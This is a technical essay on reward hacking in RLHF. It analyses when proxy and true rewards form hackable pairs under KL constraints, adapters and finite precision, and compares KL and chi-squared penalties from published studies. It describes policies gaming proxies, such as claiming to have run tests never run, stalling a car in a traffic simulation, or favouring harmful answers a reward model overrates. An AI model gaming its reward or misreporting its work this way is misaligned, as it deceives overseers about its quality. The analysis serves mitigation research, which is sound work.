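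We must also compare the two rewards again on the responses that remain, because a mask can change whether the pair is hackable. If we forbid any one of the three responses in the example, the proxy and the true reward agree on which of the other two is better. With only two responses, agreement on the order makes the rewards equivalent, so the pair becomes unhackable. A mask that removes every disagreement between the rewards can therefore make a hackable pair unhackable, which no KL ball around a fully positive base policy can do. But finding such a mask requires knowing where the proxy is wrong, and if three or more responses remain, the proxy must match the true reward on the relative sizes of the differences as well as the order.

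A cut-off may also apply to the policy during training, and then the set of surviving tokens can change as the probabilities change. If no token is exactly at the cut-off, small changes in probability leave this set the same, so the argument works for policies near the base policy.

### Tokens and whole responses

There are two ways to describe the KL ball for a language model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats the prompt as the only state and the whole reply as one action, so the KL divergence compares two distributions over replies. Kwa and colleagues instead compare the distributions over actions, which for a language model are tokens, in the states that the new policy reaches.

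The two descriptions give the same total divergence if one adds up the token divergences along each response and averages over the new policy's responses. Suppose responses have two tokens, each A or B, and the base policy always picks A or B with equal probability. A new policy picks A as the first token 60% of the time, which contributes 0.020 nats. After a first A, it picks A again 80% of the time, which adds 0.193 nats in those 60% of cases. After a first B, it matches the base policy and adds nothing. The total is 0.020 + 0.6 · 0.193 ≈ 0.136 nats, and comparing the probabilities of the four whole responses gives the same figure. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) builds the penalized objective similarly, working backwards from the last token and subtracting β times the divergence at each one.

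A ball defined by total divergence is therefore the same set of policies under both descriptions, and it contains an open set under both. For responses of at most T tokens, changing every token probability by less than a fraction √(r/T) of its base value keeps the total divergence below r nats, provided the fraction is below 1. With a limit of 1 nat and responses of at most 400 tokens, every token probability in every context can change by up to 5% of its base value.

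Limiting the divergence at each token is a different constraint from limiting the total. A total of 10 nats over a 200-token response averages 0.05 nats per token. A policy could spread that divergence evenly, or it could match the base policy everywhere except at one position, where it always picks a token that the base policy picks once in 22,000 times. A cap of 0.05 nats at every token, in every context, would allow the first policy and exclude the second. But every token probability can still vary by about 22% of its value under that cap, so the capped set also contains an open set, and every pair of non-trivial, non-equivalent rewards is hackable on it.

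## Policy sets that could escape: finite sets, model families and training paths

A KL ball includes every policy near the base policy, but a training run can reach only the policies that its network can represent. Because the network has a fixed number of parameters, each stored at finite precision, the set of reachable policies contains no open set, and Theorem 1 does not apply to it. Some proxies that the theorem would exclude can therefore be unhackable on this set, but there is little reason to expect a learned reward to be one of them.

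### Finite precision

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to make a 7.6-billion-parameter language model better at mathematics by training only 13 numbers. Each number has 16 bits, so training could choose among at most 2^208 policies, or about 4 × 10^62. If developers train all the parameters at the same precision, the limit is still finite, at about 2^(122 billion).

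Theorem 2 therefore guarantees an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, as long as the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. But its proof stops at the first new tie, so this proxy may differ from the true reward only by giving equal value to one pair of policies, out of roughly 10^125 pairs in the 13-number case.

Sometimes one tie between policies forces others. In the cleaning-robot example of Skalse and colleagues, suppose the owner decides that the attic doesn't matter as long as the other two rooms are clean. Rewards for rooms add up, so the attic must be worth nothing in every case, and the eight combinations of rooms form four tied pairs. Existing ties also limit what a proxy can ignore. The reward in the earlier table for the two-state environment ties two of the four policies. Any non-trivial reward that keeps this tie ranks the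 four policies either in the same order or in reverse, so a non-trivial proxy can't drop any further distinctions.

A learned reward is unlikely to benefit from Theorem 2, because the extra proxies depend on exact ties. If neither reward ties any two policies, the rewards are unhackable only if they put every pair of policies in the same order, which makes them equivalent. A reward model outputs real numbers, so two different policies would get the same average reward only by coincidence, and training the model on human comparisons does nothing to limit its errors to harmless ties. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

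Finite precision allows a proxy to be slightly wrong without reversing any ranking. In the earlier prompt, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3. This pair would be unhackable if all probabilities had to be multiples of a quarter, but hackable if they could be multiples of a fifth. Replacing a policy that always gives B with one that gives A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time raises the proxy from 1 to 1.2 and lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.8.

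The tolerance shrinks as the precision improves. With multiples of a thousandth, the proxy becomes hackable once it overrates C by more than about 0.002.

### Families with few parameters

Even without rounding, a network has too few parameters to produce an open set of policies. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a distribution over three-token responses to a single prompt has about 10^15 probabilities that can vary independently. A network with 7.6 billion parameters can produce only a lower-dimensional subset of these distributions.

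Developers often train far fewer parameters than the network has. A low-rank adapter leaves the original weights fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices to each chosen weight matrix. According to Morris and colleagues, the smallest standard adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million parameters. Their method trains a short list of numbers that multiply fixed random matrices. On a benchmark of grade-school word problems, training 13 numbers raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Training a single number gave a 4% improvement.

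*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. In all four pairs of models tested, an adapter trained to imitate the reinforcement-learned model on 100 problems matched that model's accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks. The adapters had 0.27–0.49% as many parameters as the base models. Useful training can therefore take place within a family of policies that has very few parameters compared with the base model.

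A thin set of policies can still allow hacking. The gradient lemma of Bhamidipaty and colleagues assumes an open set of policies, but its proof requires only that values change smoothly and that small steps are possible in every direction. Both conditions hold if we vary a network's parameters instead of its action probabilities. This extension is a short deduction from their proof and has not been published as a theorem.

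Suppose an adapter has two parameters with the following effects near the base policy.

| Change | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Raise parameter 1 by one unit | +2 | +1 |
| Raise parameter 2 by one unit | +1 | +3 |
| Lower parameter 1 by 0.8 and raise parameter 2 by 0.6 | −1 | +1 |

Raising either parameter improves both rewards, but raising one while lowering the other can raise the proxy and lower the true reward. The values of a real network are not exactly linear in its parameters, but a small enough step in the same direction has the same effect. The KL divergence also changes continuously with the parameters, so any KL ball around the base policy contains some of these steps. Finite precision matters only if the required step is too small to store.

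With two or more parameters, this kind of trade is possible unless the two gradients point in the same direction wherever both are nonzero. For 13 parameters, ruling it out requires 12 ratios between the gradients' components to match at every such setting, and an adapter's design doesn't ensure that they do.

In special cases, the proxy and the true reward can rank a family's policies the same way, even if the proxy is wrong about many responses. Suppose a reward model overrates answers in verse, but no setting of the adapter changes how often the model writes verse or which verse it writes. The error then adds the same amount to every policy's proxy value, so the two rewards are equivalent on this family, though they would be hackable on the set of all policies. A thin family can therefore make a flawed proxy safe, but as with a mask, confirming this requires knowing what the proxy gets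 wrong.

A small family does help with a different problem. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the adapter design from Morris and colleagues, with as few as one trained number, to bound how well training on a verifiable reward carries over to new prompts. A textbook calculation shows why the number of policies matters. With N possible policies and m training prompts drawn at random, the average pass rate on the training prompts is, with 95% confidence, within

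√((ln N + ln 40) / 2m)

of the pass rate on new prompts, for all N policies at once. For 2^208 policies and 7,500 prompts, the size of the word-problem dataset, this is about 10 percentage points. For 2^(122 billion) policies, the bound exceeds 100 percentage points and is useless. Both pass rates come from the same automatic check, so even a tight bound leaves the gap between the check and the true reward untouched.

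### Paths with one parameter

With only one free parameter, a policy can move forwards or backwards along a single path, but it can't offset a change in one parameter with a change in another. If both rewards rise all the way along the path, no two policies on it form a reversal, so the pair is unhackable there. In the example above, this would happen if the developers trained only parameter 1 and its effects on the two rewards kept the same signs.

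The simplest path consists of all mixtures of two policies, where a weighted coin flip at the start of each response decides which policy to follow. The visit counts along this path lie on a straight line, the case that Theorem 2 had to exclude, so every non-trivial pair of rewards is either equivalent or hackable on the path.

The policies that a training run passes through usually form a curved path, as do the optimal policies for a gradually decreasing β. Along such a path, the true reward can rise for a while and then fall. If the proxy rises throughout, the proxy and true reward are an unhackable pair on the path exactly when the true reward never falls. A path can therefore escape the impossibility results, but showing that it does requires measuring the true reward or proving something about that particular path.

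Skalse and colleagues give two examples of infinite policy sets that contain no open set, and the proxy can be unhackable on only one of them. Both examples use three policies, A, B and C. The true reward ranks A above B and B above C (say, with values 2, 1 and 0), while the proxy ranks A highest and ties B with C (say, with values 2, 1 and 1).

One set contains A and all the mixtures of B and C. Every mixture has a proxy value of 1 and a true value between 0 and 1, and A is better than all of them on both rewards. The proxy is equal for mixtures that differ in true value, but it never reverses a ranking, so the two rewards are unhackable without being equivalent.

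The other set contains the mixtures of A with B and the mixtures of A with C. A policy that follows A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time has a true value of 1.2 and a proxy value of 1.6. One that follows A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time has a true value and a proxy value of 1.4. The proxy ranks these two policies in the wrong order, so the true reward and the proxy are a hackable pair on this set.

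In the hackable set, both rewards rise along each line towards A, and the reversal appears only when we compare policies on different lines. The same can happen with two training runs. Suppose both start from a base policy worth 0 on both rewards. One run moves in a straight line towards a policy worth 1 on both, and the other towards a policy worth 2 on the true reward and 1 on the proxy. After 60% of the first run, its policy is worth 0.6 on both rewards. After 40% of the second, its policy is worth 0.8 on the true reward and 0.4 on the proxy. Developers who choose between these two policies by proxy reward will pick the worse one, even though neither run lowered the true reward.

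### Comparing only two policies

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that hackability alone does not determine how well the trained policy performs. One can instead ask whether the pair of proxy and true rewards is hackable on a set containing only the trained policy and the base policy. If training raised the proxy reward, the pair is unhackable on this set exactly when training did not lower the true reward.

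Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, prove a guarantee of this kind. Their method starts with a reference policy, which plays the role of the base policy, and a proxy written by a person. Each round trains a policy on the current proxy, collects preferences between its behavior and the reference policy's, and learns a correction to add to the original proxy. The next round trains on the corrected proxy. They show (Corollary 4.4) that if the trained policy is the same in two successive rounds, the corrected proxy and the true reward are unhackable on the set containing only that policy and the reference policy.

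The proof compares complete episodes of behavior, which for a language model would be responses. The trained policy is optimal for the corrected proxy, so each of its episodes has a proxy reward at least as high as that of any episode from the reference policy. The corrected proxy also agrees with every collected preference, so the true reward of the trained policy's episodes must be at least as high too. The trained policy's average true reward is therefore at least as high as the reference policy's.

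This requires strong assumptions. Training must find an exact optimum, and the preferences must be free of error and cover every pair of episodes the two policies can produce. The preferences must also rank episodes by regret, meaning how far the choices in an episode fall short of optimal ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that people may not judge complete episodes this way.

For a language model, the assumptions are more demanding than they look. The proof implies that the trained policy's worst response is at least as good as the reference policy's best. But the reference policy is a pretrained model, which normally gives every possible response some probability, including the best one. So the assumptions can hold only if every response the trained policy can give is optimal under the true reward, which makes a guarantee that it is no worse than the reference policy redundant.

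The method can still work when the assumptions fail. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested it on simulated pandemic policy, insulin dosing, traffic control and a small grid world, using simulated preferences that included random errors. In all four settings, the trained policies outperformed the reference policies on the true reward.

With a language model, developers can also test the two-policy condition by asking people to compare the trained model's responses with the base model's. The result extends to any mixture of the two policies, because a mixture's value is the weighted average of their values, but not to policies that further training might reach. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the repaired reward in the insulin task for much longer than during the repair, performance on the true reward eventually deteriorated.

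## How much harm a KL ball still permits

Even if a proxy is hackable within 0.001 nats of the base policy, it may disagree with the true reward within that distance only about differences too small to matter. The possible harm depends on how far the true reward can fall inside the KL ball. A radius of a few thousandths of a nat keeps the fall small, but a radius of 10 nats allows policies that always do something the base policy does once in 22,000 responses.

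### Ignoring small disagreements

Bhamidipaty and colleagues relaxed their definition for world models so that two models count as exploitable only if each prefers a different policy by more than a tolerance ε. The same change works for rewards. A proxy and a true reward are ε-unhackable on a set of policies if the set contains no π and π′ with

J_proxy(π′) − J_proxy(π) > ε and J_true(π) − J_true(π′) > ε

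At ε = 0, this is the original definition of unhackability. For larger ε, the scale of the rewards matters. Dividing the proxy by a million leaves its ranking of policies unchanged but makes almost any pair ε-unhackable, so a useful bound should depend only on the true reward.

Suppose every response has a true reward between 0 and 1. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, a policy's average true reward differs from the base policy's by at most √(KL/2). Two policies in a ball of D nats can differ from the base policy in opposite directions, so their true rewards differ by at most

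2 · √(D/2) = √(2D)

The pair is therefore ε-unhackable on the ball for any proxy whenever ε is at least √(2D). For a tolerance of 0.1, D can be at most 0.005 nats. This limit is nearly tight. If the base policy answers correctly half the time, policies that answer correctly 45% and 55% of the time are each about 0.005 nats away, and their true rewards differ by 0.1.

At a KL divergence D of 0.5 nats, the bound √(2D) reaches 1, the full range of the true reward, and no longer rules anything out. The corresponding bound on losses relative to the base policy, √(D/2), reaches 1 at 2 nats. Ziegler and colleagues trained towards KL targets of 6 and 10 nats, above both thresholds.

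If the proxy reward is within c of the true reward on every response, no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward by more than c while lowering the expected true reward by more than c. The two rewards are therefore c-unhackable on every set of policies, however far those policies are from the pretrained model. But Laidlaw and colleagues found that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

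### The cost of one behaviour

Let p be the probability that a response from the base policy shows some behaviour, such as claiming to have run tests that it never ran. The closest policy that always shows this behaviour keeps the responses that have it, in their original proportions, and drops the rest. Each remaining response becomes 1/p times as likely, so

KL = ln(1/p)

The formula does not include the reward, so it gives the same distance for a harmless behaviour as for a disastrous one. If the base policy does something once in a thousand responses, the closest policy that always does it is 6.9 nats away. The distance depends on the total probability of all responses that show the behaviour, which can be one in a hundred even when each 200-token response has negligible probability.

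A policy that shows the behaviour only some of the time can have a smaller KL divergence from the pretrained model. The table gives the highest rate of the behaviour that a policy can reach within each KL radius.

| Radius (nats) | Base rate of 1 in 1,000 | Base rate of 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.56% | 0.09% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 22% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 80% | 41% |
| 10 | 100% | 76% |

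Even the 0.005-nat ball, which keeps average true rewards within 0.1 of each other, allows a one-in-a-million behaviour to become almost 900 times more common. This is consistent with Pinsker's inequality because the true reward has a range of 1, so a behaviour that occurs 0.09% of the time can lower the average by at most 0.0009. If the behaviour is a thousand times worse than an ordinary bad answer, the range and the bound are both a thousand times larger.

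The KL divergence in the training objective is an average over prompts, so a behaviour that appears only on rare prompts adds even less to it. Always showing a one-in-a-million behaviour on one prompt in a thousand adds 13.8/1,000, or about 0.014 nats.

The rule also gives the distance from the base policy to the nearest policy that is always wrong. That distance is 2.3 nats if 10% of the base policy's answers are wrong, and 4.6 nats if 1% are. It grows only logarithmically as the base policy improves, so a limit of 10 nats still permits a policy that is always wrong unless the base policy fails less than once in 22,000 responses.

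Training will not necessarily produce these policies. A policy that always shows the behaviour scores higher than the base policy on the penalized objective only if it raises the average proxy reward by more than β · ln(1/p). With Ziegler and colleagues' β of 0.1, a once-in-a-thousand behaviour needs a gain of 0.69 standard deviations in proxy reward. If the reward model gives the behaviour a low score, the policy is still inside the ball, but the objective does not push training towards it.

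### Wording and plans

Some critics argue that the KL penalty works mainly at the level of sentences. They say it prevents gibberish but does little to restrain the plan a text carries out, so a model can still hack its reward blatantly in long, natural paragraphs.

This argument has some support from the arithmetic. If each response follows one plan, the total divergence splits into two parts:

KL(responses) = KL(plans) + average KL(wording, given the plan)

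If a policy always follows a plan that the base policy follows one time in a thousand, and otherwise writes exactly as the base policy would, its KL divergence from the base policy is 6.9 nats however long its responses are. If it instead keeps the base policy's mix of plans but changes the style by 0.05 nats per token, the divergence is 10 nats over 200 tokens and 100 nats over 2,000. A slight change of style throughout a long answer can therefore add far more divergence than a change of plan.

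The KL penalty restrains plans that the base policy hardly ever follows. Suppose a plan requires five unusual choices, and the base policy makes each of them 1% of the time after the earlier ones. The plan then has a probability of one in ten billion, and always following it requires a KL divergence of about 23 nats from the base policy. If only the first choice is unusual, and the base policy nearly always continues the plan from there, the divergence is about 4.6 nats. A language model often continues what its text has already begun, so even a plan with many steps can require little divergence. The penalty depends on the plan's overall probability under the base policy, so it restrains a harmful plan no more than an equally probable harmless one.

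### A guarantee from correlation

A guarantee that holds at larger distances needs some information about the proxy. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw and colleagues use the proxy's correlation with the true reward. They call a proxy r-correlated if this correlation is r > 0 over the states and actions the base policy visits. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. They describe the base policy as the behaviour the designer had in mind when writing the reward, or the behaviour that produced the data for learning it.

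In their traffic simulation, the proxy reward is the average speed of all vehicles, and the true reward is higher when commutes are shorter. The two are correlated under ordinary driving. But a policy trained only on speed stops a car on the on-ramp indefinitely, so highway traffic never slows for merging cars and the cars behind the stopped one wait forever. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so that correlation is little evidence of how the two rewards compare when it happens.

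To turn correlation into a guarantee, measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The best linear prediction of the true reward is then r times the proxy reward. The prediction error has a variance of 1 − r² and averages zero under the base policy, but its average can change when the policy changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change is at most √(1 − r²) · √χ², where

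χ² = Σ (μ(s,a) − μ₀(s,a))² / μ₀(s,a)

Here μ and μ₀ are the visit counts of the new policy and the base policy, scaled to add up to one. It follows that

true gain ≥ r · proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)

Laidlaw and colleagues predict the proxy from the true reward instead, and their Theorem 5.1 has a slightly different form:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

Both inequalities hold. The published one is stronger whenever it guarantees an improvement, while the other can give a tighter limit on losses. If r is 0.5, χ² is 1 and the proxy reward has not changed, the published inequality allows the true reward to fall by 1.73 standard deviations, while the other allows a fall of only 0.87.

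The theorem's bound is nearly tight for the earlier prompt with responses A, B and C. The proxy had a correlation of 0.98 with the true reward, and the changed policy lowered the average true reward by 0.01, where the theorem allows a fall of at most 0.0101. With the tilted policy for β = 3, the average true reward rises by 0.33, and the theorem guarantees a rise of at least 0.28.

### Why the penalty uses the square root of χ²

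The theorem leads to a new training objective,

proxy reward − λ · √χ², with λ = σ · √(1 − r²)

where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. Any policy that scores higher than the base policy on this objective also has a higher true reward. The weaker the correlation, the larger the penalty, which, as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains, encourages the policy to stay close to the base policy.

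An ordinary KL penalty cannot give this guarantee. As the three-response example showed, the penalty becomes negligible relative to the change in reward when the step is small enough. The square root of χ² avoids this because it shrinks in proportion to the step, as the change in reward does.

KL divergence also grows too slowly for large changes, because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while χ² averages the ratio itself and subtracts one. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to one half gives a KL divergence of only 6.2 nats but a χ² of about 250,000.

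This makes the theorem hard to use at the distances training often covers. Since χ² is at least e^KL − 1, a policy 10 nats from the base policy has a χ² of at least 22,000. With a correlation of 0.98, the theorem guarantees an improvement for such a policy only if the proxy reward has risen by at least about 30 standard deviations.

If proxy rewards are normally distributed under the base policy and training reaches the tilted policy exactly, the theorem guarantees that the true reward improves up to a KL divergence of about 0.28 nats for a correlation of 0.5, 1.4 nats for 0.9 and 2.4 nats for 0.98. The true reward may keep rising beyond these distances, but the correlation alone no longer guarantees an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that for every correlation between 0 and 1, there are environments in which some policy improves both rewards but the theorem cannot guarantee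 an improvement for any policy.

### Actions and visited states

The theorem compares visits to states because small changes in action probabilities can add up. Suppose that at each step the base policy has a 1% chance of making an irreversible mistake, and training raises this to 2%. The divergence at each step before the mistake is only about 0.004 nats. But over 50 steps, the change raises the share of runs that contain the mistake from 39% to 64%.

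Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalizing the average divergence between action distributions cannot guarantee an improvement in true reward, for almost any measure of divergence and any way of scaling it. For every r between 0 and 1, they construct an environment in which some policy scores higher than the base policy on the penalized objective but has a lower true reward. A similar problem occurs in their insulin simulation, where the proxy puts weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that tends to give slightly less insulin stays close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

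For a chatbot that gives one reply to one prompt, the two kinds of divergence are equal. Laidlaw and colleagues show that this also holds for KL divergence when each token is a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. They expect the two to differ once developers train language models on multi-turn conversations or tool use.

### How the χ² penalty performs

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five settings, including a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. In the grid world, the proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better). The penalty results use the strength that performed best.

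| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.68 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Training without a penalty led to reward hacking in all five settings. A KL penalty on actions prevented this but improved little or not at all on the base policy in the pandemic and insulin settings. Penalizing visits worked much better in those two settings, and the choice between KL and χ² mattered less than the choice between actions and visits. A KL penalty on visits scored −48.9 for insulin and −10.24 for the pandemic, where it was the best result.

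In the language model experiment, penalizing differences in actions is equivalent to penalizing differences in visits, so only the choice of divergence matters. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy was a reward model with 70 million, and a reward model with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. The best χ² penalty beat the best KL penalty by only 0.13, but χ² penalties worked over a much wider range of strengths. The median true reward was above the base policy's for χ² coefficients from 0.0008 to 0.08, but for only two of the KL coefficients tested, 0.025 and 0.08.

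The χ² results also varied less between runs. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the χ² models' answers beat the base policy's 52.0% to 54.0% of the time. The range for the KL models was 11.9% to 53.8%, because one of the five runs had hacked its reward.

These comparisons make both penalties look better than they would in ordinary training, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose each penalty's best coefficient. The 8-billion-parameter model was also an imperfect stand-in for the true reward. They found that it too could be hacked, so they did not report a policy trained on it directly.

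The language model experiment is also not a direct test of the theorem. It penalized χ² itself instead of its square root, and the best coefficient was about a thousandth of the proxy's standard deviation. The theorem's formula would give a coefficient that small only for an almost perfect proxy. The results therefore support χ² as a practical penalty, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover them.

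Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, arrived at χ² while studying a different problem, alignment from a fixed dataset. They showed that KL regularization is too weak to prevent overfitting. Their method changes one line of direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model, and they prove that it is robust to overoptimization.

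### Accurate reward models with bad optima

A learned reward can easily have a high correlation with the true reward under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if its mean squared error is at most a tenth of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 0.9. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a sufficiently small average error guarantees low regret, meaning a small shortfall in true reward from the best policy. But they also show that for any fixed error, there are data distributions on which a reward model can have that error and still lead to a policy with high regret. Similar problems persist when training penalizes distance from a base policy.

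The guarantee for small errors is weak when some responses are very rare. If the rarest response has probability q, an average error of e allows an error of up to e/q on that response. If q is one in a million, the average error must be below one ten-millionth to guarantee that every error is below 0.1. Language models give many responses probabilities far smaller than one in a million.

A prompt with three kinds of answer shows how a KL penalty can fail. The reward model gives good and fair answers the correct reward but gives harmful ones 3 instead of 0. The last two columns show the tilted policies.

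| Answer | True reward | Proxy reward | Base policy | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1 | 50% | 88.8% | 0.1% |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 7.3% | under 0.001% |
| Harmful | 0 | 3 | 0.0001% | 3.9% | 99.9% |

The reward model's average error under the base policy is three millionths. With β = 0.2, training raises the average true reward from 0.75 to 0.92, although harmful answers become much more common. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy is 13.8 nats from the base policy and its true reward is 0.001.

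A larger β solves the problem for this reward model, but the average error is not enough to determine how large β must be. If the harmful answer were ten times rarer and its reward ten times higher, the average error would be the same, but training would fail at β = 0.2 as well. Knowing the range of the proxy reward helps, because the tilted policy can multiply a response's probability by at most exp(range / β). With a range of 3 and β = 0.5, this factor is about 400, so the probability of a one-in-a-million answer stays below one in 2,400. If the proxy reward is unbounded, this limit does not apply.

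Under the objective of Laidlaw and colleagues, the policy in the last column would score below the base policy. The correlation between the two rewards is 0.99993, but χ² is about a million, so the penalty is 12 standard deviations and the proxy gain is 9.

However, this requires knowing the correlation to four or five decimal places, and the harmful answers that keep it below 1 appear once in a million responses. A developer who estimated it from 10,000 responses would have a 99% chance of seeing no harmful answers. The measured correlation would then be exactly 1, which would set λ to zero and remove the penalty.

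## The regularized optimum as a Bayesian posterior

A KL ball contains many policies, but training with a KL penalty has only one optimum, the tilted policy. Korbak and colleagues interpret this policy as the result of a Bayesian update, with the base policy as the prior and the proxy reward as the evidence. On a single prompt, the update never lowers the true reward if the proxy ranks the responses correctly, even though the ball around the base policy is still hackable. A single badly overrated response can make the update lower the true reward, even if the base policy almost never gives that response.

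### Deriving the tilted policy

For one prompt, let r(y) be the proxy reward of response y. The penalized objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

Since r(y) equals β · ln exp(r(y)/β), both sums fit under one logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · ln[ π(y) / (π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The products π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) are positive but do not add up to one. Dividing them by their sum Z turns them into a probability distribution, the tilted policy π*:

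π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only at the tilted policy π*, so π* is the unique optimum. Training on the penalized objective amounts to reducing the policy's divergence from π*. The penalty uses a different divergence, which measures distance from the base policy.

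We can check this on the earlier case of two equally likely responses with rewards 0 and 1. With β = 1, Z is 1.859, so the highest possible value of the objective is ln 1.859, or 0.620. The base policy scores 0.5, and the shortfall of 0.120 equals its divergence from the tilted policy in nats.

### Prior and evidence

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the evidence given that possibility, then renormalizes. The tilted policy has the same form, with π₀(y) as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the probability of the evidence. The match is exact if no reward is above zero, as Korbak and colleagues assume, because exp(r(y)/β) is then a probability. Subtracting a large enough constant from every reward makes them all zero or less without changing the tilted policy. If r(y) is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, the tilted policy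 is the base policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

This also gives a way to sample from the tilted policy without training. We draw responses from the base policy and keep each one with probability exp(r(y)/β). The kept responses follow the tilted policy exactly.

The analogy is weakest in how β is set. In an ordinary Bayesian update, the reliability of the evidence determines how much it counts, whereas here the developer decides by choosing β. With β = 1, an extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by about 2.7, and with β = 0.1 by about 22,000. Halving β squares every evidence factor, as though a second, independent judge had given each response the same score. But there is only one reward model, so lowering β makes the posterior more confident even though there is no new evidence.

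Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to explain why the penalty works. Without it, training on even a flawless reward would put all the probability on the top-scoring responses, a failure they call distribution collapse. Better exploration would not prevent this, because maximizing reward alone does not favor variety. They think variety matters even when one answer is best, since the spread of a model's answers shows how uncertain it is, and methods that pool many samples often beat the single most likely output.

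The argument needs a qualification when several responses tie for the top score. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that every distribution over passing responses earns a perfect score under a pass/fail reward. The objective then allows the model to collapse onto a single response but doesn't require it.

Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximizing reward without a KL penalty makes text degenerate, while some distribution-matching methods that are not equivalent to reinforcement learning give results comparable to reinforcement learning with the penalty. From this they infer that the good results come from matching a target distribution. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, treats KL-penalized reinforcement learning as a special case of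 distribution matching.

This explains well why the penalty preserves fluency and diversity, but it has little bearing on reward hacking. Korbak and colleagues took the reward model as given, and one limitation of such training they list is that reward models are proxies whose errors a policy can exploit.

### Choosing a target and approximating it

The Bayesian reading splits fine-tuning into two tasks, which Korbak and colleagues call modelling and inference. Developers first choose a target distribution, then find a way to sample from something close to it. Exponentiating a reward is only one way to choose a target. If a chatbot must never curse, the target can be the base policy with all cursing responses removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up.

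Inference can also take several forms. Reinforcement learning adjusts a network's parameters until its distribution is close to the target, which statisticians call variational inference. Another method approximates the same target at the time of use by discarding bad samples and drawing again. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) presents a more efficient method for agents whose parameters are inaccessible. It runs several copies of an agent in parallel, uses a small trained model to predict each copy's future reward, and repeatedly drops unpromising copies and duplicates promising ones. As the number of copies grows, the results approach samples from the tilted policy. On three benchmarks (online shopping, science experiments and a crafting game), the method beat prompting and, with enough computation, also beat agents trained by reinforcement learning.

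The split separates failures where the target is wrong because the reward is wrong from failures where a good target is badly approximated. Errors in the proxy reward are errors in the target, so a better sampler does not remove them. With more copies, Hwang and colleagues' method would reproduce a reward model's mistakes more faithfully.

### When a correct ranking is enough

As β falls from infinity towards zero, the tilted policies form a one-parameter path that starts at the base policy. How the true reward changes along this path follows from a short calculation. Raising 1/β by a small amount changes ln π*(y) at the rate

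proxy(y) − average proxy reward

so responses that score above the current average become more likely and the rest less likely. Multiplying this rate by π*(y) and by the true reward of y, and then adding up over all responses, gives

rate of change of the average true reward = Cov(true reward, proxy reward)

The covariance is taken under the current tilted policy, not the base policy. Dymetman states the standard special case in which the two rewards are the same. The covariance is then the variance, which is never negative, so the average proxy reward never falls along the path.

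To find the covariance's sign, draw two responses y and y′ independently from the current policy. The covariance equals

½ · E[(true(y) − true(y′)) · (proxy(y) − proxy(y′))]

If the proxy never reverses the order of two responses, the two factors never have opposite signs. The covariance is then at least zero under every policy, so the true reward never falls, whatever the base policy and however small β becomes.

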